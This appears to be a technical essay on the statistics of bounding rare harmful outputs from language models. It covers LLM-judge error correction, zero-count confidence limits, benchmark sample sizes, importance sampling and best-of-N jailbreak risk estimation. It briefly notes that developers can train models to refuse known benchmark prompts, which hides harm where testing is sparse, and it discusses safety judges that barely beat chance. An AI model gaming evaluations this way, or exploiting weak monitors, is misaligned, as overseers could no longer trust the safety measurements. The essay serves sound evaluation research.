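In the comments on *The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, So8res argues that the objection to guarantees for every possible function also applies to this example. If the harm rates of reviewed prompts provide no information about the rest, a reasoner should stay uncertain about the rest. Demanding a guarantee anyway means preparing for an adversary who hides harm where reviewers seldom look. Someone who expects such an adversary should have a prior in which harm depends on the review probabilities, and can then learn the right answer.

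Another commenter answers that no adversary is needed. Similar problems arise constantly in the study of cause and effect, and almost any unequal selection probabilities will cause the failure. On this view, a Bayesian who designs a prior to match the frequentist result is using Bayesian machinery with a frequentist justification. Ritov and colleagues construct such a prior. The expected harm rate for prompt i is

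exp(τ/g_i) / (1 + exp(τ/g_i)),

where g_i is its selection probability and τ is one unknown number to learn from the data. They think that this may satisfy a pragmatic Bayesian who treats a prior as a tool, but not one for whom it must express an honest belief.

So8res's reply is stronger for AI testing than for most surveys. Developers know which public benchmarks evaluators use and can train their models to refuse those prompts, so an evaluator can reasonably believe that harm is more common where there is less testing. That belief is a legitimate reason to include the selection probabilities in the prior. An evaluator who doesn't hold it should use the Horvitz-Thompson estimate or, better, give every output the same chance of review, which removes the problem for both schools.

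### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Better sampling does not correct the errors of the judge that labels the outputs. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which another AI model reviewed for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. If the sessions are independent and none is flagged, the upper bound on the flagged share is 0.07%, and the judge's error rate then matters far more than sampling error.

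Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity, s, is the share of truly harmful outputs that it flags, and specificity, c, is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. If h is the truly harmful fraction, the flagged fraction is

p = s · h + (1 − c)(1 − h).

Solving for h gives a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) attributes to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978:

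h = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Suppose the judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. It flagged 4 of 200 outputs, so the corrected estimate is (0.02 − 0.01)/0.79, or 1.3%. This corresponds to about 2.5 expected harmful outputs, of which the judge flags 2.0 and misses 0.5. The other 2.0 expected flags are on harmless outputs. If the two error rates are exact, the same formula turns the Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.55% to 5.04% into 0% to 5.1%.

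The estimate is very sensitive to specificity and would be zero at 98%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a specificity of 91/94, or 96.8%, for GPT-5.4 in deciding whether pairs of items from scientific reviews were similar. A safety judge with that specificity would wrongly flag about 6 of 200 outputs from a harmless system, which is more than the 4 flagged here, so the corrected estimate would be negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates fell below zero because the specificity was estimated from only three human labels.

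An upper limit on harm is easier to correct because false positives can only raise p, so h is at most p/s whatever the specificity. In the AI-reviewer study, the model caught 61 of 70 similar pairs, which gives a 97.5% lower limit of 77% on its sensitivity. If a safety judge had the same record and flagged none of 200 outputs, the 97.5% upper limit on p would be 1.8%. Dividing by 0.77 gives an upper limit of 2.4% on h, with at least 95% confidence because both limits hold together at least 95% of the time.

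A clean sample is weak evidence that harmful outputs are rare if the judge misses most of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that found only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in a system for handling customer transactions. If a judge caught only a fifth of harmful outputs, the upper limit on their share after a clean sample of 200 would be 7.4% rather than 1.5%.

Evaluators estimate the two error rates from a calibration set scored by both people and the judge, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes. The calibration set has to resemble the test data. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 human-verified samples to check safety judges on the strange outputs that attacks produce, and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. An evaluator who used error rates measured on ordinary harmful text to correct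 an attack test would therefore get misleading results.

According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction can increase the total error. The correction's variance grows like 1/(s + c − 1)², which becomes infinite for a judge that performs no better than chance. Asking the same judge repeatedly helps little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. On one benchmark, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

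A Bayesian must also account for these errors. A prior on h alone is no longer enough, because the probability of the flagged count also depends on s and c. With a good calibration set, however, Bayesian and classical methods give similar intervals. Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, add the judge's average score on a large sample to the average difference between human and judge scores on a small one. In a synthetic example with a true rate of 73.3%, 5,000 judge scores alone gave a narrow interval around 70% that missed the true rate. Adding 100 human labels gave an interval that included the true rate and was much narrower than the one from the human labels alone. The Bayesian and classical intervals for this estimator were virtually identical.

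Rare harms are harder to bound, because the small human sample may contain none of the judge's mistakes. If people check 200 randomly chosen outputs and find no harm that the judge missed, missed harms could still make up 1.5% of all outputs. Scoring another million outputs with the same judge would not lower that figure. Evaluators can learn more from the same number of human checks by raising the probability of checking outputs that the judge nearly flagged, recording the probabilities used, and applying Horvitz-Thompson weights to the results. This helps only if missed harms are concentrated among those outputs.

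## How rare a harm a small sample can bound

Even with independent draws and a perfect judge, 200 clean outputs can't show that harm is very rare. If all n outputs are clean, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the harmful fraction p is about 3/n, so a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many clean outputs. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 clean outputs, and 1 in a million requires about 3 million. A Bayesian can report a much lower limit from the same 200 outputs, but only with a prior that already favours very low rates.

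### Three priors that differ near zero

A clean sample of 200 is almost as likely if p is 1 in 10,000 as if it is 1 in a million, so it shifts the odds between these two rates by only 2%. In general, a clean sample of n barely changes how plausible a person finds one rate well below 1/n relative to another.

Beta(a, 1) priors show this clearly because they give p a probability of x^a of being below x, so smaller values of a put more belief near zero. The table shows what three people with such priors should believe after seeing 0 harmful outputs in 200.

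| Prior | Belief that p is below 1 in 10,000, before the sample | The same belief after it | 95% upper limit on p | Chance that the next output is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.01% | 2% | 1.48% | 0.50% |
| Beta(0.5, 1) | 1% | 16% | 0.95% | 0.25% |
| Beta(0.1, 1) | 40% | 71% | 0.29% | 0.05% |

The clean sample sharply lowers all three people's belief that p is above 1%, from 99%, 90% and 37% to 13%, 4% and less than 1%. But their upper limits are roughly 3.00/n, 1.92/n and 0.58/n, so the highest is about five times the lowest however large a clean sample gets. Priors usually matter less as data accumulate, but here that would happen only if some outputs were harmful.

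Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that the usual "noninformative" priors are not really noninformative when the count is zero, and they recommend using existing knowledge. In their example, an old contrast agent for X-rays caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a new one caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. A prior with a mean of 0.15%, and 95% of its probability below 0.75%, gives 0.11%. That is sixteen times lower, but it depends on the new agent resembling the old one, which data from 167 patients can hardly confirm.

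They also warn that a cautious limit can backfire when someone uses it in a further calculation. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder, in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder below 2%. Their own estimate of that rate raised her chance to 5.3%, so the cautious limit understated the danger. An evaluator would make the same mistake by using an upper limit on a judge's false-alarm rate to decide whether a flagged output was truly harmful.

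Browne replied in *Letters to the Editor* that someone unwilling to state a prior will still want the confidence limit. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) offers a method for an assessor who can defend only part of a prior. The assessor states a few beliefs, and the method searches all the priors consistent with them for the one that gives the worst forecast.

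Suppose an evaluator says only that they are 90% sure p is at most 0.1%. Before any testing, the worst-case chance that the next output is harmful is 10%, because the other 10% of belief could all sit at p = 100%. After 200 clean outputs, Salako and Muhammad's formula gives a worst case of 0.12%, because the sample makes high rates very implausible. No clean sample, however large, can bring the worst case below 0.1%, because a prior concentrated at 0.1% fits the evaluator's statement and clean outputs never move it. To get a lower figure, the evaluator has to defend a belief about rates below 0.1%.

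### From a small rate to a large number of outputs

These differences matter because deployed systems answer so many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The system produces one harmful output a day on average, and has a 63% chance of producing at least one on any given day.

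A clean sample of 200 is far too small to show that a system is this safe. Its upper limit of 1.5% allows about 15,000 harmful outputs a day. From the same evidence, the three people in the table would forecast averages of about 5,000, 2,500 and 500 a day. To promise at most one a day on average, with 95% confidence and no prior, a developer would need 3 million clean outputs drawn from real use.

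A clean sample is also weaker evidence about the next sample than many people assume. After 0 harmful outputs in 200, a uniform prior gives a 6.1% chance of four or more in the next 200, so the 95% upper limit for that sample is 4. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, note that others have wrongly treated 3 as a reasonable upper limit on the number of future events.

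Engineers who certify aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At a rate of one per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They argue that no existing method could demonstrate that level of reliability for complex software.

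Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers did this. By the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was about 70 times, because the frequent faults had appeared early and the remaining ones were rare. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired system requires a long run without failures after the repair. Retraining a language model raises the same concern, so an evaluator can't simply count harmless outputs from before the retraining as evidence about the retrained model.

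### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur calculates how far a clean result should move someone's belief. Let pu be an elevated harm rate and ps an acceptable one. A clean sample multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

Λ0 = [(1 − pu)/(1 − ps)]^n.

If the unacceptable rate pu is 2% and the acceptable rate ps is 1%, a clean sample of 200 multiplies the odds in favor of the acceptable rate by 7.6. If pu is 0.1% and ps is 0.05%, the factor is only 1.1, so someone who began with even odds would end up 52.5% sure of the acceptable rate.

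Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which a single result could move the odds, given a fixed testing budget. For a fixed list of prompts, the result most favourable to the developer is no harmful outputs, so the ceiling on evidence for safety is Λ0 at the largest n the budget allows. Rescoring or repackaging the same results can't raise this ceiling. Applying a more sensitive judge to the outputs themselves could, because it would count more outputs as harmful and so raise the rates being compared.

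Solving for n gives the sample size that a target factor requires. If τ is the desired value of Λ0, then

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − pu)/(1 − ps)], which is about −ln τ / (pu − ps).

Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one and gets these sample sizes:

| What a clean result should achieve | pu = 1% | pu = 0.1% | pu = 0.01% | pu = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the odds of acceptable risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
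| Multiply them by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Multiply them by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Comparing with a much safer alternative reduces the required number of samples by at most half, even if the acceptable rate is exactly zero.

The target factor depends on how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who starts with even odds, and thinks releasing a dangerous system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should require a factor of 100. Reaching it takes 915 clean outputs if the elevated rate is 1%, and over 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

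As an illustration, Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that anyone could afford. Testing then can't provide much evidence against elevated rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, because even a clean result wouldn't double the odds against them. This boundary depends on the budget, and it falls as automation makes trials cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini say that they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. The claim that testing can support, and the level of confidence in it, depend on the system and the evidence. They add that as computers made huge tests feasible, other doubts became more important, such as whether the program that checks the test results is trustworthy. The same doubt applies when an AI judges the outputs.

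### When one harmful output outweighs a clean result

If the sample contains exactly one harmful output, it multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

Λ1 = (pu/ps) · [(1 − pu)/(1 − ps)]^(n − 1).

Consider a test of 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, used to compare harmful-output rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Seeing no harmful outputs is 1.30 times as likely under the lower rate, while seeing exactly one is 1.54 times as likely under the higher rate, so a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. If both rates shrink while one stays twice the other, the first factor approaches 1 and the second approaches 2.

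If the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate, a clean result and a single failure carry equal weight when the elevated rate is about ln 2/n, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.35% for 200. Kaur says that above this rate a clean result outweighs a single failure, by a factor of 1.4 on a logarithmic scale when the elevated rate is 1%.

That claim needs a qualification, which follows from Kaur's formula. When the elevated rate is more than twice the crossing point, a single harmful output is also evidence for the lower rate, because the evaluator would have expected more harmful outputs at the higher rate. At an elevated rate of 1%, one failure in 520 prompts favours the acceptable rate by a factor of 6.8, and a clean result favours it by a factor of 13.7. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean result stronger, only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and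 0.27%.

One harmful output that others can reproduce may also be enough to show that the system can produce that harm at all, but no number of clean outputs can show that it can't.

### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites. If a model's true harmful fraction is 1 in 1,000, AdvBench's 520 prompts will produce no harmful outputs 59% of the time, and StrongREJECT's 313 prompts will produce none 73% of the time. Even the largest suite, a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench, would produce none 12% of the time. If the true fraction is 1%, seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, enough to bring the chance of seeing no harmful outputs below 5%.

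A run with no harmful outputs always gives an upper bound on their share. The bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, for 520 prompts and 0.14% for 2,100. Kaur recommends publishing this bound instead of reporting only that no harmful outputs occurred.

Comparing two models' harm rates is harder than bounding one. Kaur computed the chance that each suite would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% (its power). It was 23% for AdvBench and 59% for the SafetyBench subset, and reaching the conventional 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model. With 520 prompts per model, the expected numbers of harmful outputs are 5.2 and 2.6, and the difference of 2.6 is smaller than its standard deviation of 2.8. A developer could therefore have good evidence that a new model's harm rate is below 1% but almost none that the model is safer than its predecessor.

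The audit measures the suites' sizes, not their quality, because the number of prompts is the only input that differs between them. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and the figures also assume that prompts are independent. The suites also differ in what they test, since XSTest's 250 safe prompts check whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions.

### Designs that use more than a count

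Evaluators have several ways to learn about harms too rare for plain sampling to bound. Each requires extra information or an extra assumption, and none gives an upper limit on p as general as Clopper-Pearson's.

| Method | What it gives | What it covers | Finite-sample guarantee | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling with Clopper-Pearson limits | Upper and lower limits on p | Any stated source | Yes | Independent draws |
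| Importance sampling | An estimate of p, with no bound | One prompt, or a population with a further model | No | Access to the model's weights |
| Adding up known harmful outputs | A lower bound on p | One prompt | Yes, with certainty | Exact output probabilities |
| Predicting the first unsafe output | A lower bound on the number of generations | New prompts, on average | Yes, with a margin | Many prompts for calibration |
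| Modelling repeated attempts | An estimate of risk after N attempts | A population of prompts | No | An assumed spread of harm rates |

### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues fix one prompt and draw responses from an altered version of the model that produces harm more often. They then correct for the alteration. If P(x) is the original model's probability of response x and Q(x) is the altered version's, the estimate is

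(1/n) · sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the harmful responses.

A response that the sampling favours is given less weight, as with Horvitz-Thompson weights. The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered version can produce every harmful response that the original can.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 and the altered version once in five, with the same mix of harmful responses. Each harmful response from the altered version then has a weight of 0.0005. If we draw 500 responses from it, about 100 will be harmful, and the estimate will be about 0.01% with a standard error of 9% of that value. Ordinary sampling from the original model would need 1.25 million responses to be as precise, and a sample of 500 would contain no harmful responses 95% of the time.

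Alterations used in practice are less ideal. Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful queries and report that their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also say that 500 samples can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

The first figure is well supported for moderately rare harms. The second is harder to check because the benchmark was 10,000 ordinary samples per query. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, those samples contain one harmful response on average, and a count of one gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.00025% to 0.056%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is less reliable at very low rates. Their comparison plots also leave out queries with no harmful responses in the benchmark, which are the queries for which an evaluator would most want the method.

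Such estimates are hard to score on a logarithmic scale, because an estimate of zero has infinite error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

The main danger is a kind of harm that the altered version seldom produces. Suppose half of the original model's harm is of a kind that appears once in 100,000 altered responses. A sample of 500 altered responses will miss it 99.5% of the time. The estimate will then be about 0.005%, half the true value, with a misleadingly small standard error. The method is unbiased only because, in the other 0.5% of samples, one heavily weighted response pushes the estimate above 1%. Without further assumptions, an upper limit that allowed for such harms would need about as many samples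 as before.

A single prompt is also a narrow target. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the queries harmlessly, the estimated probability of harm sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one model and query, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They therefore estimate the risk of many prompts and use the results to forecast the worst prompt among n new ones. If G(r) is the share of prompts whose risk is at most r, then

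P(at least one of n prompts has risk above r) = 1 − G(r)^n.

They used 30% of their reworded queries to forecast results for the other 70%, and report that the forecasts were accurate. But they split 7,725 versions of only 309 queries at random, so most queries probably had versions in both parts, which makes forecasting easier than it would be for new queries.

The 1/n limit also applies to the forecast, with prompts in place of outputs. If none of about 2,300 tested prompts had a risk above r, the 95% upper limit on the share of prompts that do would be 0.13%. The test therefore could not rule out a 99.9% chance that about 5,400 new prompts would include at least one. Any lower forecast depends on a model of how quickly prompts become rarer as risk rises beyond the observed range.

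### Adding up known harmful outputs

Nazeri and colleagues obtain a lower bound with no sampling error. For a fixed prompt, a language model assigns an exact probability to each possible response, and p is the total probability of the harmful ones. The total probability of the harmful responses that a search has found is therefore a lower bound on p, however poorly the search works, and more searching can only raise it. The method also assumes that a partial response judged harmful stays harmful whatever follows, so the search can count all its continuations at once.

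They compared it with Clopper-Pearson at the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens, which is enough for only about 11 to 95 complete responses, judging by the bounds they report. None of these responses was harmful, so Clopper-Pearson gave a lower bound of zero and upper bounds between 3.8% and 28.4%. The new method usually gave a positive lower bound, but it was at most about 1.3 in a million and often far less. For one prompt and setting, the two methods together placed p between 0.00004% and 5.2%.

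Such a lower bound can prove that a system fails to meet a standard, but not that it meets one. For example, it would disprove a developer's claim that the rate for that prompt was below 1 in 10 million. To bound p from above in the same way, one has to add up the probabilities of harmless responses, as the BEAVER verifier does. Proving a rate below 1 in a million then requires finding harmless responses that make up more than 99.9999% of the total probability.

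### Predicting the first unsafe output

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many responses a prompt will produce up to and including the first unsafe one. Call this number T. If each response is independently unsafe with probability p, then

P(T > m) = (1 − p)^m,

and T averages 1/p. The prediction is a number L, chosen separately for each prompt, such that T is at least L for 90% of new prompts. At p = 0.1%, for instance, the best possible L is 106.

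The method trains a model to predict T from the prompt, then tests the predictions on fresh prompts. Before sampling, the evaluator sets a limit on the number of responses per prompt. The method uses known selection probabilities to correct for prompts on which sampling stopped too early to check the prediction. It then adjusts the predictions until the estimated share that were too high is at most 10%. The responses to one prompt may depend on each other, as in conversations where earlier answers influence later ones, but the prompts must be independent draws from one population.

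The guarantee holds in finite samples but includes a margin. With m calibration prompts, coverage falls below 90% by at most

√( (2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ) / m ),

except with probability δ. Here γ is the largest correction weight and is at least 1. For 200 prompts and δ = 5%, the margin is at least 32 points, so the guaranteed coverage is no more than 58%. Davidov and colleagues used nearly 20,000 calibration prompts, for which the margin can be as small as 3 points. Their whole experiment generated about 30 million responses, and actual coverage was close to 90%.

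Even a large L doesn't bound p. Suppose a tenth of prompts always produce harm and the rest never do. Then any L, however large, is correct for 90% of prompts, although p is 10%. The guarantee also doesn't hold within a subgroup, as Davidov and colleagues point out, so a developer can't pick the prompts with the highest predictions and assume 90% of those predictions are correct.

### Risk after many attempts

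Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. They assume that the success rate θ varies between requests according to a Beta(α, β) distribution. All N attempts on a request fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives, for large N,

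share with at least one success ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent α determines how fast risk grows. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average success rate is 9% per attempt, and 1,000 attempts succeed on 89% of requests. If every request had the same 9% rate, 50 attempts would already succeed on 99%.

In practice, Feng and colleagues fit α to the observed counts and project forward from the share S(n) that succeeded within n attempts:

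S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^α.

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. If α is 0.1, it is 68%. A system that looks safer on the first attempt may therefore look worse after many. Feng and colleagues found such a reversal when they tested the same model in two ways. The method with the lower success rate at first had the higher one by the 15th attempt.

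Their forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. This is good evidence for the model over a tenfold range. But each request needs its own 100 attempts, so a set of 159 requests, as in their simulations, takes 15,900 outputs. Their confidence intervals are large-sample approximations that also depend on the Beta assumption.

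The exponent α describes how success rates are distributed near zero, as a does in the Beta(a, 1) priors, and 100 attempts carry little information about that region. A request with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99% chance of failing all 100 attempts, so it usually looks the same as one that can never succeed. Its chance of succeeding at least once is still only 9.5% in 1,000 attempts, but nearly 100% in 100,000. A forecast for 100,000 attempts based on only 100 therefore depends mainly on the assumed shape of the distribution.
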